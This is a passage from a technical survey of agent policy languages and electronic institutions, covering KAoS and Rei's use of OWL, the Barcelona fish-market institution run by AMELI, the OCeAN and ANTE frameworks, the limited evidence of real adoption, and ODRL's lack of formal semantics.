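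KAoS first checked whether an action satisfied the OWL part of a policy, then compared the values named in the map. This worked for individual requests. To compare two policies that contained maps, KAoS needed an extension to its theorem prover, and Uszok and colleagues had only begun to explore that extension with Stanford. Without it, a checker that looked only at the OWL part could report false conflicts, such as one between a permission to send grades to one's own students and a ban on sending them to anyone else's students.

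### Missing facts

OWL reasoners work under the open-world assumption, so they treat a fact missing from the data as unknown rather than false. If a database lists no criminal record for Kim, the reasoner concludes nothing about whether Kim has one. This suits the web, where another site may hold the missing fact. It also helps find loopholes, because the reasoner considers every request that the stated facts don't rule out. That was how Pellet found the manager who was also a developer.

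Access control, by contrast, usually refuses a request unless the available facts justify it. A default such as "tyranny" in KAoS provides part of this behaviour, but it doesn't help when a rule depends on something being absent.

Kolovski met this problem when he translated WS-Policy, a standard for stating the requirements of web services. A service may offer two alternatives, A and B, and require a client to satisfy exactly one. If the data shows that a client satisfies A but contains nothing about B, the reasoner cannot conclude that the client qualifies, because the client might also satisfy B. Kolovski called such results "non-intuitive" and replaced "exactly one" with an ordinary "or", plus a statement that the alternatives exclude each other.

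The grade rule has a related problem in its approval clause. The KAoS encoding uses `daml:toClass`, a universal restriction, which requires every approval of the message to come from the director. It doesn't require there to be an approval. A message with no approvals satisfies the clause, in the same way that a person with no children can truthfully state that all their children are doctors. In symbols,

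∀hasApproval.⊥ ⊑ ∀hasApproval.Director

where ⊥ is the class with no members and ⊑ means "is a subclass of". The left side is the class of things with no approvals, and all of them belong to the class on the right. To require an approval, the author must add ∃hasApproval.Director, which means "has at least one approval from the director". Unless another part of the ontology requires an approval, the published policy permits an encrypted message that nobody has approved.

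The open-world assumption makes the clause behave even more strangely. Suppose that a message's description lists the director's approval and no other. Unless the ontology allows at most one approval per message, an OWL reasoner cannot infer that every approval came from the director, because the description may omit others. If the description doesn't mention approvals at all, the reasoner can't tell whether the message satisfies the clause. But if the description states that there are no approvals, the message satisfies it.

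KAoS avoided much of this trouble when it checked a live request, because the Guard only compared the request's values with those in its table. The outcome for an unapproved message would have depended on how the Guard's code treated an empty field. Conflict handling, however, used the class itself. When KAoS narrowed the registrar's ban to remove its conflict with the grade policy, the part of the ban about approvals would have covered only messages approved by someone other than the director, so messages with no approval would have remained permitted.

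The encoding also omits grades, so it covers any encrypted message from a professor to a student. OWL could easily have expressed a condition about grades and the approval requirement. The only part it could not express was the link between professors and their own students. The mistake in the approval clause was probably not isolated, because a later KAoS policy for airport printers, in the paper by Toninelli and colleagues, also uses only universal restrictions.

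### Exceptions

OWL is monotonic, meaning that new facts can add conclusions but never remove any. Many policies consist of a general rule with exceptions. For example, employees may book travel, but suspended employees may not. From the general rule and the fact that Kim is an employee, a reasoner concludes that Kim may book. If someone then adds the fact that Kim is suspended, the reasoner also concludes that Kim may not book. It cannot withdraw the first conclusion, so the two contradict each other.

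A policy author can write the exception into the rule, so that it applies only to employees who are not suspended. The reasoner can then apply the rule to Kim only if it can prove that Kim is not suspended, and under the open-world assumption, the lack of a suspension record does not prove that.

In a draft of their survey *Access Control and the Resource Description Framework*, Kirrane, Mileo and Decker raised a similar difficulty with roles, arguing that because OWL is monotonic, a system cannot remove an assertion that a user has a certain role. An anonymous reviewer asked why a framework could not keep the logic monotonic and handle such changes outside it. This is a good objection, and KAoS already worked that way, since its own software applied priorities after the reasoner had found the relevant policies. Kolovski's subtraction of higher-ranking denials also produces ordinary OWL classes.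 Both methods work, but the exceptions depend on code or a translation that another OWL tool would not have. This weakens the claim that any tool able to read OWL could analyse KAoS policies without KAoS.

### Worst-case complexity

The designers of OWL restricted the language so that reasoning would always finish, but it can still take extremely long. Computer scientists classify problems by how the time needed for the hardest cases grows with the size of the input. For checking whether an ontology is consistent, or whether one class includes another, the results are:

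| Version | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|
| OWL Lite (2004), used by the second version of Rei | EXPTIME-complete |
| OWL DL (2004), used by KAoS and Kolovski | NEXPTIME-complete |
| OWL 2 DL (2009) | 2NEXPTIME-complete |
| OWL 2 EL, QL and RL (2009), restricted profiles | Polynomial time |
| OWL Full | Undecidable |

EXPTIME covers problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. NEXPTIME covers those it could solve in exponential time if it guessed correctly at every choice, and 2NEXPTIME is the same but allows doubly exponential time. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. No algorithm can solve every case of a complete problem for any of these three classes in polynomial time. If each additional statement doubled the work, a machine that performs a billion steps a second would need more than 36 years for 60 statements.

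Real policies are rarely that hard, as Kolovski's running times show. The larger practical problem is that an administrator cannot easily predict which additions to an ontology will slow the reasoner. KAoS did its reasoning in advance, so a slow inference delayed an administrator rather than every agent in the system.

OWL's restricted profiles allow faster reasoning but can express less. OWL 2 EL, for instance, suits very large vocabularies but lacks general negation, which Kolovski's translation needs to subtract denials.

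### Hybrids, AIR and SHACL

By 2005 the designers of KAoS and Rei were working on the same problem from opposite starting points. KAoS had added role-value maps to its ontologies, and Rei had adopted OWL syntax while keeping its variables. But Rei's engine used OWL only for facts about the world and could not reason about the policies themselves, so it still could not detect conflicts in advance or tell a traveller which policies govern a printer before the traveller tries to use it.

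Toninelli and colleagues, who included Bradshaw from KAoS and Kagal from Rei, proposed using description logic to classify and compare policies and logic programming to apply them. In their example, Alice is waiting at an airport and shares music from her laptop with anyone in the same place. Bob wants some files but doesn't want to drain his battery by trying every device nearby. His device retrieves Alice's policy from hers and uses the ontology to compare it with his own. When he requests a file, a rule with variables checks whether the two are in the same place at that moment.

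The proposal would have used whichever logic suited each task better. But someone would have had to keep the two versions of a policy consistent, and the authors acknowledged that linking the logics was complex. They pointed to existing work on a fragment the two logics share, but did not build or test a hybrid.

Others adapted the reasoner. Kolovski mentions an extension of OWL with default rules, which apply unless something contradicts them. To keep reasoning decidable, its developers applied the defaults only to individuals named in the data. The extension made exceptions easier to write, but policy authors could no longer rely on a standard OWL reasoner.

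Kagal's later work at MIT favoured rules and led to AIR, a rule language for semantic web data. An AIR rule can have an "else" branch for cases where the engine finds no match, so an author can specify what should happen if there is no approval. The engine also records which facts and rules led to each conclusion, so it can explain to a user why an action complied with a policy or violated it. AIR is better suited to judging particular cases than to comparing policies in advance.

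Some practitioners eventually gave up OWL. In *Why I Don't Use OWL Anymore*, Polikoff describes switching in 2017 to SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, which became a W3C standard for validating data that year. She had used OWL since 2002 or 2003 and had trained people in many organisations to use it. If an OWL model requires each person to have a date of birth, a record without one causes no error, because OWL assumes the date may exist somewhere else. SHACL reports the missing date as a violation. Polikoff writes that this open-world assumption kept surprising even people with more than five years' experience of OWL. The approval clause in the grade rule suggests that specialists could also write something other than what they meant.

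Polikoff co-founded TopQuadrant, which sells data-modelling software, and was writing about business data in general, not policies for agents. Her account is one vendor's experience, but her examples are easy to verify. For instance, OWL cannot express the rule that a start date must come before an end date.

For the grade rule, a SHACL constraint requiring at least one approval would catch the message that the KAoS encoding lets through. But SHACL validates only the data it receives, so it would not check all possible requests to find whether a developer could write reports by also being a manager.

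## How did an electronic institution govern its agents?

The designer of an electronic institution wrote out the whole course of business in advance, whereas KAoS and Rei checked whether particular actions were allowed when agents already at work attempted them. Inside the institution, an agent could only send a message that the rules allowed at that moment or move from one activity to another. Any other action, including payment and the delivery of goods, had to take the form of a message.

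The version with the fullest set of tools came from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) near Barcelona. *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2004) describes its main parts: a dialogical framework, scenes, a performative structure and normative rules.

### The four parts

The dialogical framework settles who can take part and what they can say. Formally, it is a list of six items,

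⟨O, L, I, R_I, R_E, R_S⟩

O is an ontology of the things agents talk about, such as boxes of fish and prices. L is the language for message content. I is a set of labels for what a message does, such as "inform" and "commit". R_I contains the staff roles, R_E the roles open to outsiders, and R_S the relations between roles. In the fish market, the staff are an auctioneer, an accountant, a supervisor and two administrators, one for buyers and one for sellers. Outside agents can be buyers or sellers but never staff. One relation in R_S prevents an auctioneer from also being a buyer.

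Every message has the form ι(speaker, hearer, φ, t), where ι is the label, φ the content and t the time. A bid of €110 for box 17 would be

commit(buyer, auctioneer, bid(17, 110), 10:42)

The designer draws each scene as a graph whose nodes are states of the conversation and whose arrows are the messages or timeouts that lead from one state to the next. The designer also sets how many agents may play each role and in which states they may enter or leave.

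The performative structure connects the scenes into a network. Agents move between scenes through transitions, which work like lobbies. In an "or" transition, each agent chooses where to go next, while in an "and" transition, agents wait for one another before they move on. Each arrow specifies which roles may follow it and under what conditions.

Normative rules carry consequences from one scene to another. With one message on each side, a rule looks like this:

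uttered(s, w, i) ∧ e → uttered(s′, w′, i′) ∧ e′

An obligation in an electronic institution is always a duty to send a message. If an agent has sent a message of type i in state w of scene s, and condition e holds, then a message of type i′ that satisfies e′ must follow in state w′ of scene s′. For example, an agent that accepts an offer in a trading scene must later send a payment in a settlement scene.

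### A buyer at the fish market

d'Inverno and colleagues specify the central scene of the fish market in full. The auction is a Dutch one, so the auctioneer calls out falling prices and the first buyer to bid gets the fish. Suppose that a restaurant sends an agent with €200 of credit to buy hake.

The agent asks to join, registers as a buyer and moves on to the auction. The scene admits one auctioneer and up to 100 buyers, who can enter only before the auction starts and leave only after it ends. The conversation then follows these arrows:

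| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The auctioneer offers a box at its starting price | Bidding |
| Bidding | 200 milliseconds pass without a bid, and the price drops by one step | Call price |
| Call price | The auctioneer calls the new price, which must be above the seller's reserve price | Bidding |
| Call price | The price has reached the reserve, and the auctioneer withdraws the box | End |
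| Bidding | A buyer without enough credit bids | Bidding |
| Bidding | A buyer with enough credit bids | Winner declaration |
| Winner declaration | The auctioneer announces the sale, and the price comes off the buyer's credit | End |

Say the box starts at €130, with a reserve of €90, and the price drops in steps of €5. Nobody bids until €115, when a rival with €60 of credit does. The scene stays in the bidding state, as if the rival had done nothing, and the price drops to €110. The restaurant's agent bids, the auctioneer announces the sale and the agent's credit falls to €90. The auctioneer's account receives a percentage of the price as a fee.

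Variables in the messages keep their values for the rest of the scene. Once the auctioneer has offered box 17 at €110, a bid is valid only if it is for box 17 at €110. The rule about professors and their own students needed this kind of matching, which KAoS lacked in OWL.

After the auction, the agent enters an "or" transition with two ways out. One leads to the accountant's office, where buyers collect invoices and goods, and the other leads out of the market. Only buyers whose list of purchases is empty can take the second, so the restaurant's agent has to go to the accountant. At closing time, an "and" transition holds the auctioneer, the accountant and the two administrators until all four have arrived, and then they leave together.

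The real fish market has rules that this simplified version omits. If two buyers bid at the same price, the auctioneer restarts the round at a higher price. A buyer who bids without enough credit receives a sanction and cannot return until the accounting office reactivates the account. In the electronic scene, the sanction is unnecessary because the software discards such a bid.

The table above follows the paper's prose description. The formal version mistakenly allows the auctioneer to announce a sale only if the price is at or below the reserve. Since the auctioneer may call only prices above the reserve, no sale could ever go through. d'Inverno and colleagues wrote the example to explain their model, and the mistake is easy to fix, but their own method of checking would have missed it. They show by hand how to verify that every role that can enter a scene can also reach a state where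 it may leave. The auction passes because the arrows lead from start to end, but the check doesn't consider whether the conditions on those arrows can ever hold.

### Specifying with ISLANDER

A designer would draw these scenes and transitions in ISLANDER, a graphical editor, and add the messages and conditions. ISLANDER then looked for errors in the specification. Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, in *Modeling Agent Institutions*, list the checks:

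- The specification declares every role and term that its messages use.
- Every role in a scene has a way in and a way out.
- Every state of a scene is reachable from the first one.
- An agent that takes on an obligation can reach the scene where it has to fulfil it.

Neither KAoS nor Rei has an equivalent of the last check. For the travel firm in the first section, this check would mean verifying that an agent that must send receipts has access to the accounts department.

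ISLANDER saved the result as an XML file. Developers could test the institution in a simulator called SIMDEI before opening it to outsiders. Another tool, aBUILDER, generated agent skeletons that could already move through the scenes, so developers only had to program the agents' decisions.

### Running the institution with AMELI

AMELI was the program that ran the XML file. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues describe it in *AMELI* as made up of four kinds of agents. An institution manager admits participants and starts new scenes. Each scene has a scene manager, which tracks the conversation, and each transition has a transition manager, which controls who moves where. Each participant also has its own governor.

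Participants can communicate only with their governors. When the restaurant's agent bids, the following happens:

1. The agent sends the bid to its governor.
2. The governor forwards it to the scene manager.
3. The scene manager looks for an arrow from the current state that matches the message, and checks the conditions on it.
4. If the bid is valid, the scene manager moves the conversation to the next state and sends the bid to the auctioneer's governor, which passes it on.
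5. The agent's governor reports that the bid succeeded, or that it failed and why.

Esteva and colleagues show a test market in which a buyer called BIGWire tries to bid for 0 units at €18. The scene manager finds that the message violates a condition, BIGWire's governor reports the failure, and the other traders never receive the bid.

An agent can also query its governor to find out which scenes it may enter, who is present, what state the conversation has reached and which obligations are still open. An agent written by an outside developer therefore doesn't have to infer the state of the market from the messages it happens to receive.

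Governors also apply the normative rules, using a rule engine called JESS to split each norm into two rules. When an agent accepts an offer of €110, the first rule adds "pay €110" to the agent's list of obligations and creates a second rule that waits for a payment of exactly that amount. When the payment message arrives, the second rule deletes the obligation and then itself. Esteva and colleagues describe no penalty for an agent that never pays. A designer could enforce the payment by making it a condition for leaving, much as the fish market does with purchases.

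### Regimentation and its limits

This is regimentation, in which a message that breaks the protocol has no effect on the market. If an agent bids without credit, for example, AMELI rejects the bid. AMELI therefore doesn't need to infer an agent's intentions or detect bad behaviour afterwards.

But regimentation only works for actions inside the software. *Regulated MAS*, by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, gives the example of a bank, which can make it impossible to overdraw an account but can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the balance. Likewise, the fish market's software can reject a bid but can't stop a seller from delivering spoiled hake. Noriega and colleagues conclude that regimentation is viable only in "totally controlled scenarios", and they cite electronic institutions as a system originally built that way. Noriega had developed the fish market model himself,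 so the criticism applies to his own work.

d'Inverno and colleagues report three arguments for letting agents break rules even where software could prevent it. Human legal systems work this way, and regulated agent systems may have to take on similar tasks. Breaking a rule sometimes serves the common goal better than following it. And autonomy is pointless if an agent cannot choose to disobey.

The second argument is the most persuasive. A designer who writes every permitted message in advance will fail to foresee some situations, and agents in a regimented system cannot work around the omission. If the hake is about to spoil and the accountant's office is down, no agent can release the fish first and settle the bill later. The third argument is weaker, because an agent that can decide what to buy and how much to bid has plenty of autonomy even if it cannot overdraw its account. Fornara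 and colleagues think electronic markets may need full regimentation but conflict resolution may not.

### OCeAN and ANTE

Two other frameworks let agents break norms. Fornara and colleagues compare the designs of these frameworks with that of electronic institutions. The group includes developers of all three systems, but they did not run the same market on each.

OCeAN, from the University of Lugano, distinguishes power from permission. If an agent lacks the power to perform an action, the attempt is void. If it has the power but not the permission, the action takes effect and counts as a violation. Suppose a fish auction house forbids its auctioneer to sell to relatives. If a buyer announces "sold", nothing happens, because only the auctioneer has the power to close a sale. If the auctioneer sells to a cousin, the cousin owns the fish and the auctioneer has broken a norm. AMELI could express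 the first case but would have to treat the second the same way, by blocking the sale.

To detect that an agent has violated an obligation, a system must establish that a required action did not happen by its deadline. OCeAN's developers first specified their concepts in notation based on UML, a standard for software diagrams, and then in a logic of events and time. Their prototype in that logic ran an English auction but scaled badly as they added agents and concepts. In 2009 they began moving to OWL. Under OWL's open-world assumption, a missing fact is not treated as false, so they had to add software that treats a payment as not made if none is recorded by the deadline.

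ANTE, from the University of Porto, governs contracts. Agents can deal with one another anywhere, unobserved by the institution. Trusted third parties report the events that matter, which are movements of goods, money and information. For example, a bank might report a payment and a courier a delivery. ANTE compares these reports with the obligations in the contract.

Suppose a wholesaler promises a restaurant 50 kilos of hake between Thursday and Friday, but delivers on Saturday. ANTE records a violation of the time window, and what follows depends partly on whether the restaurant still wants the fish. The contract's norms determine any penalty. If they don't cover the case, ANTE can apply default rules from a more general agreement, an idea its developers took from contract law. ANTE also reports the violation to a component that rates agents' trustworthiness, which other agents can consult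 before signing a contract with the wholesaler.

The developers also tested a way to adjust the size of penalties. Heavy penalties deter agents from breaking contracts, but they also make signing one riskier, so a market with very heavy penalties might have few violations because it has little trade. Their model is meant to keep compliance high without discouraging trade.

| | Electronic institution run by AMELI | OCeAN | ANTE |
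|---|---|---|---|
| An agent attempts a forbidden action | The action has no effect | It is void without power, and a violation without permission | Agents act freely, and violations of obligations have consequences |
| How the system learns of actions | Every message passes through a governor | The environment registers events | Trusted third parties report them |
| Main pressure to comply | Nothing else is possible | Norms that define violations | Penalties and reputation |

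A system that relies on sanctions needs less control over agents than AMELI did. But unlike AMELI, it needs someone to observe violations and establish who was to blame, and it needs offenders to have something to lose, such as a deposit or a reputation. An agent that can leave and return under a new name has little reason to care about its reputation.

The Barcelona group later added ways to handle violations. Designers could assign some staff agents to punish misconduct, and could write a separate list of norms, some strict and some breakable, which an inference engine applied to each message before the scene's own rules. If a message broke a breakable norm, the engine triggered a corrective action. These additions made the institution more like OCeAN and ANTE, but agents could still act only through its messages.

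### Later tools

The Barcelona developers changed their tools as they ran into limitations. The 1997 fish market program implemented an auction house, and a different institution would have needed a different program. With ISLANDER and AMELI, a designer only had to load another XML file to run a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both submit prices.

An institution could in principle admit humans as well as programs, but few people want to write messages such as commit(buyer, auctioneer, bid(17, 110), 10:42) to bid for a box of fish. The group therefore added a web interface called HIHEREI, and an extension of aBUILDER generated simple browser pages from an ISLANDER specification. Another project turned specifications into three-dimensional virtual worlds that people could walk through. These tools let participants avoid the formal language, much as KPAT let KAoS administrators avoid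 XML. But someone still had to design the states, messages and conditions, and participants could not send a message that the designer had left out.

AMELI also placed a central infrastructure between the agents. Developers could spread it over several machines, but one organisation still had to run it. The group proposed a peer-to-peer version in which each agent would carry a plug-in that did its governor's work. The agents would find one another, negotiate the rules and then follow them. According to d'Inverno and colleagues, the framework still lacked operations needed for each of these phases. It was also not designed for changing a protocol or adding a scene while the institution was running.

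Murray-Rust, Papapanagiotou and Robertson (2015) removed the gatekeeper altogether. In their "shadow institutions", people talk freely, and a few matching rules pick out the remarks that count as formal moves. If a buyer writes "I'll take it for 110", a rule could register a bid. Participants don't have to learn a formal language, and the institution ignores remarks that match no rule. However, the formal part captures only an outline of the conversation and cannot prevent anyone from saying anything. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that this doesn't suit every situation. An auction that has to keep buyers within their credit would still need a gatekeeper at the point of payment.

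### What the builders promised

Esteva and colleagues wrote that an infrastructure for electronic institutions should run any specification, accept agents of any design, cope with large and changing populations, and enforce the rules on agents that might be faulty or fraudulent.

As promised, AMELI interpreted ISLANDER files without further programming, an advance over methods that produced a design and left the coding to someone else. It also enforced the protocol, because agents inside the institution could communicate with one another only through AMELI.

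AMELI accepted agents of any internal design, and an agent needed only to open a connection to its governor. To do anything useful, however, it also had to use the institution's vocabulary and message format and follow its protocols. Arcos and colleagues called their systems "a-open" because they were open only to agents willing to conform. Esteva and colleagues explain that the work could be distributed among machines to handle large populations of agents, but they report no measurements. Their example shows five agents in a trading room.

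The 2012 specification precisely defined a well-formed institution, but d'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that the ISLANDER editor tested only some of the properties in that definition, and that a programmer had to build in each test. They had no automatic way to prove that an institution designed with the tools was correct.

They also left to future work the connection between an institution and the outside world, including databases, participants' identities and terms of liability. Fornara and colleagues compare this connection to the contracts that allow a dealer in old books to sell through Amazon. AMELI could lower a number called "credit" by 110, but for a restaurant to pay €110 and receive a box of hake, some organisation had to verify the traders' identities, link their accounts to a bank and take responsibility for the result.

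## How widely were these systems used?

There is no public evidence that any organisation outside the research programmes relied on KAoS or Rei in its daily work. For electronic institutions, there is one possible case of such use, a system for remote bidding at fish auctions. Most of the other recorded uses are demonstrations, in which developers show that a system can handle a realistic problem, and sponsored projects, in which an agency or company pays for a trial on one of its own problems. A trial can lead to adoption or end when its funding runs out.

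Nearly all the evidence comes from the systems' developers. They had good reason to mention satisfied users but rarely did, which suggests there were few. This evidence is weaker for military systems, because the users may not let developers write about them.

### Electronic institutions

A system called MASFIT made use of the links to traders, banks and fish that real auction houses already had and AMELI lacked. As *MASFIT* (Cuni, Esteva and colleagues, 2004) describes it, the system let buyers take part in several fish markets at once through software agents, while the auctions kept their traditional procedure. The developers also supplied tools for creating, customising and training the agents.

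Noriega (2007), in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, calls MASFIT "a production system". Each auction house runs as before, except that the buyers in the hall know others may be bidding from elsewhere on the same terms. A remote buyer can bid in person through an interface or send a team of agents with a shared buying plan. A restaurant chain, for example, could send one agent to each port and have them all stop bidding once one of them had bought enough hake. The agents can also use past prices and follow live information from every market at once, which no human buyer could do.

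MASFIT counts as adoption if auction houses used it in their ordinary business. But Noriega is not an independent source, since he helped develop electronic institutions, and "production system" may only mean that the software was ready for real auctions. It is unclear how many ports and buyers used it, how much fish they traded through it, or whether it stayed in service.

The evidence for uHelp, a later application from the same institute in Barcelona, is weaker. uHelp helps people find volunteers among their friends and neighbours, for instance to collect a child from school. *Understanding Help as a Commons* (Poblet and Sierra, 2020) presented it as a mobile app, but Osman, Rosell and colleagues still wrote in *uHelp* (2023) that they "propose" the platform. CSIC, the Spanish research council to which the institute belongs, states in its leaflet *uHelp* (2024) that an application now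 includes the technology. The council also offers uHelp to companies for licensing or joint development, but this does not show that anyone uses the app.

According to the leaflet, uHelp is efficient because of a "flooding algorithm", which spreads a request through a social network to find volunteers who meet the requester's conditions on trust and friendship. Even if uHelp became popular, this search might therefore explain its success better than the formal rules of an electronic institution. WeCurate, a tool for museum visitors, and PeerLearn, a tool for students, also came out of research projects, so their existence alone does not show that people adopted them.

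### KAoS

KAoS had a longer list of sponsors and partners. In 2004, Uszok and colleagues described three applications: managing policies for grid computing, in which organisations pool their computers; Coalition Search and Rescue; and the Semantic Firewall, a security project for web services. *Applying KAoS Services to Ensure Policy Compliance for Semantic Web Services Workflow* (2004), which they wrote with colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, describes the last two as still in development.

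KAoS's developers also worked on space missions. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a 2003 "interim report" on space applications and a 2009 paper on designing collaboration between people and machines on crewed missions. Neither title suggests a system in regular operation.

In 2007, Lockheed Martin's research laboratory applied KAoS to JBI, an American military system for sharing information. Organisations often write their policies in English and then translate them into many low-level rules about access, resources and configuration, which introduces errors. In *Dynamic policy enforcement in JBI information management services*, Donnelly, Madden and colleagues wanted to avoid these errors by using fewer policies, based on an ontology. Four of the six authors worked at Lockheed Martin, so a large company outside the original team did put effort into KAoS. However, the other two had developed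 KAoS, and the Lockheed Martin authors worked in a research laboratory.

The US Army was interested in using KAoS for networks and radios. *Toward a Flexible Ontology-Based Policy Approach for Network Operations* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes work with an Army research centre at Fort Monmouth. An administrator could write a policy in general terms about which link a network gateway should use, and KAoS translated it into commands in SNMP, a standard protocol for reading and changing the settings of network devices. KAoS could also return the frequencies and maximum power that a radio was allowed to use in the area where it was about to transmit.

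This use is further from the open agent society than the earlier projects, but the need was practical, since armed forces have to configure a lot of equipment from different manufacturers. The team had only begun to connect KAoS to JINX, a system for managing networks that several armed services share. Uszok and colleagues called KAoS the most successful and mature ontology-based policy system of its kind, which may well have been true even if nobody used it in production.

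The most significant endorsement came from Digital Policy Management, an initiative sponsored by the US National Security Agency. Its organisers wanted federal agencies to keep their policies in an executable form that security devices could download and enforce. They chose a common ontology to cover the many specialised policy languages in government. An overview for the initiative's standards subgroup named KAoS the "recommended policy ontology starting point". Bradshaw and colleagues report that by 2013 the initiative had adopted the core KAoS ontologies as the basis for future standards.

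This was adoption of a vocabulary, which an agency could use without running KAoS's Directory Service or Guards. Bradshaw and colleagues expected some agencies to translate their policies into XACML or firewall rules for existing equipment, and were working on an XACML translation themselves. A plan to base future standards on an ontology is also not production use. If an intelligence agency later used the ontology to control its own systems, there might be no public record of it.

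Bradshaw and colleagues also wrote that there was "still no real large-scale deployment of policy management as of today". They were discussing architectures for managing networks, and the remark is too broad to apply to policies in general, since the same paper calls XACML one of the most widely used access control languages. But the admission is notable because they had worked on KAoS for well over a decade and would have known of a large deployment of it unless it was secret.

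### Rei

Rei's record is shorter. Bradshaw and colleagues list three uses: Vigil, an office prototype that Kagal and colleagues built themselves; Task Computing, a Fujitsu research project; and Genoa II, a DARPA programme in which researchers combined Rei with Groove, a commercial program for shared online workspaces. Fujitsu and DARPA were outside organisations, but both were trying Rei in research.

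Bradshaw and colleagues add that Rei seemed not to have been developed further since 2005. They were not neutral, because they had built the main competing system, but the date fits Kagal's later work on AIR. Rei thus had about three years of development after the first report in 2002. An organisation choosing software for a critical system would have had little reason to pick an unmaintained language, though someone could have kept an old copy running.

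### The field's own assessments

*The Uses of Norms* (2013), by Singh, Arrott and colleagues, described all the applications of norms it collected as "research efforts, in early stages of development". The applications came from a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, and ranged from water sharing and wireless networks to computer games and driverless vehicles. The 22 authors included Noriega and Fornara, so this assessment came from people who wanted norms to succeed.

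The most ambitious case was the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a 30-year, $400 million American programme to collect and share ocean data. Its designers expected thousands of users and tens of thousands of instruments and other physical resources, with many independent owners. In one example, a teacher near Chesapeake Bay wants water acidity data for a class from a researcher with sensors in the bay, so the teacher joins a data-sharing community and accepts the obligations of membership. In another, two institutions agree to share their equipment. Either may leave, but a norm can forbid the departing institution from aborting running experiments.

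This suited rich formal governance because the owners were independent and the agreements would have to change over several decades. Singh and colleagues report that ideas about norms had guided the software's architecture from the start. However, the team was only beginning to build norms into the software and had so far produced only a prototype agent.

Agent technology in general did better. A survey in 2012 collected 152 applications from nominations and conference papers:

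| Stage | Applications |
|---|---|
| In operational use, at the time or earlier | 46 |
| Tested with live data in a company or public body | 55 |
| Research prototype | 46 |
| Indirect influence, such as standards or competitions | 5 |

Most of the successes were in what the organisers called niche markets, such as managing telephone networks and planning deliveries. The survey did not count how many of the systems used norms. A program in which agents negotiate a schedule for one company's ships would qualify for the survey, but the company controls all of those agents and may not need norms to govern them. The 46 operational systems show that companies could put agents into production, but they provide little evidence about demand for electronic institutions or policy languages.

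The survey could also have missed successful systems. Its organisers advertised mainly on agent researchers' mailing lists, and academics proposed 61% of the applications. Several researchers nominated Google's automated bidding for advertisers, but Google's engineers did not reply. The organisers also warned that confidentiality may have hidden successful applications in defence, where KAoS had most of its sponsors.

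More than a decade later, *Comparison of Multi-Agent Platform Usability for Industrial-Grade Applications* (Wrona, Ganzha and colleagues, 2024) found that industry still rarely used traditional agent platforms and that little had changed since 2005. It cites the survey but wrongly describes the 89 applications for which developers returned a fact sheet as confirmed active. It also describes newer commercial systems by Actoron, which develops the Jadex agent platform. One controls a German waste incineration plant, and another, built with Huawei, reschedules production after disruptions.

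Wrona and colleagues add that developers may use similar methods without calling them agents. The same could be true of norms. An online marketplace that suspends sellers after repeated complaints has roles, obligations and sanctions, even if its programmers don't know the research on electronic institutions. Such marketplaces show that organisations need rules of this kind, but not that anyone adopted the researchers' formal languages.

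### ODRL and data spaces

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a partial exception. It is a W3C standard for stating what people may, must and must not do with data, music or other content. Hochstenbach, Esteves and Verborgh's *Automated Policy Negotiation* gives the example of a policy that permits Alice to play a song and requires a €5 payment. An author can write such a policy in RDF and use an ontology to specify, for example, that printing a file is one way of using it.

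ODRL is used in data spaces, where organisations share data under agreed terms without handing control to a central owner. Gaia-X, a European initiative for such sharing, published an ODRL profile in 2024. The profile adapts the language to control access and use with verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements about a person or organisation. Researchers at Ghent University have since written a specification for authorization in data spaces that extends ODRL.

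The Ghent group's 2026 paper *Towards ODRL 3.0*, by Termont, Slabbinck and colleagues, argues that software can easily read and write ODRL policies but has trouble applying them. The current version, ODRL 2.2, has no formal semantics, or mathematical definition of what a policy requires in each situation. It defines many of its terms in a few sentences of English.

Suppose that a band wants to forbid downloads of its songs in the United States. ODRL lets the author attach the condition "United States" to three different parts of the policy, and each has several possible meanings:

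| Condition attached to | Possible meanings |
|---|---|
| The download | The device is in the US; the internet provider is registered there; the server is there |
| The user | The user is a US citizen; the user is in the US when the download starts; the user is there throughout |
| The whole rule | The ban applies in the US in some unspecified way; nobody may agree to or evaluate the rule there |

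A lawyer could ask the band what it meant, but a program has to use one meaning, and another company's program may use a different one.

Other problems limit what policy authors can state. ODRL applies a rule about an album to each of its tracks, so an author cannot write a rule for the album alone. An author also cannot allow an artist to remix or cover a song but not do both, because ODRL splits the ban in two and forbids each action. An author can specify that permissions override prohibitions, or the reverse, but Hochstenbach and colleagues point out that if two policies that apply together make opposite choices, the result is void.

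Hochstenbach and colleagues reviewed software for four tasks an agent would need to negotiate over data: checking whether an action complies with a policy, finding contradictions between policies, working out what a policy requires, and agreeing on a new one. Developers had used Prolog, OWL, SHACL and several other languages, without a common formal basis. When a policy language has no formal semantics, the developers of each implementation in effect decide what a policy means. A company could then check a contract with one tool and enforce it with another based on a different interpretation.

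Work on these gaps is under way. A W3C community group is drafting a formal semantics, although Termont and colleagues object that the draft describes the results an evaluator should return without giving an algorithm for reaching them. Researchers in Ghent have built a reference evaluator and 68 test cases that developers can use to check whether their programs agree. Each test case has a policy, a description of the situation and the expected result.

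ODRL has spread further beyond its designers than KAoS or Rei did. An organisation that routinely states the terms for its data in ODRL has adopted the language, but whether it has adopted rich formal governance depends on what its software does with the policy. If the software only checks a credential and releases a file, it is using ODRL for simple authorization. If it also tracks whether the recipient pays or deletes the data after 30 days, it is governing obligations. A standard or published profile doesn't show which of these the software does.

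Creative Commons licences suggest why a language can be useful even without an engine to enforce it. Villata and Gandon explain, in their part of the review by Singh and colleagues, that Creative Commons recommends a semantic web vocabulary for stating what a licence permits and prohibits. A photographer can attach such a licence to a picture and a search engine can find it, but people still decide whether someone has broken the terms. Two companies can similarly use an ODRL policy as a record of what they agreed.

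## Which policy engines did industry adopt, and how do they work?

Companies adopted engines that decide one request at a time. XACML came first, in 2003, followed by the cloud providers' own permission languages, Open Policy Agent, systems modelled on Google's Zanzibar, and Cedar. Like KAoS, these engines separate the component that makes a decision from the one that enforces it, but unlike KAoS, they leave the application to work out what is happening and to follow up afterwards.

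### XACML

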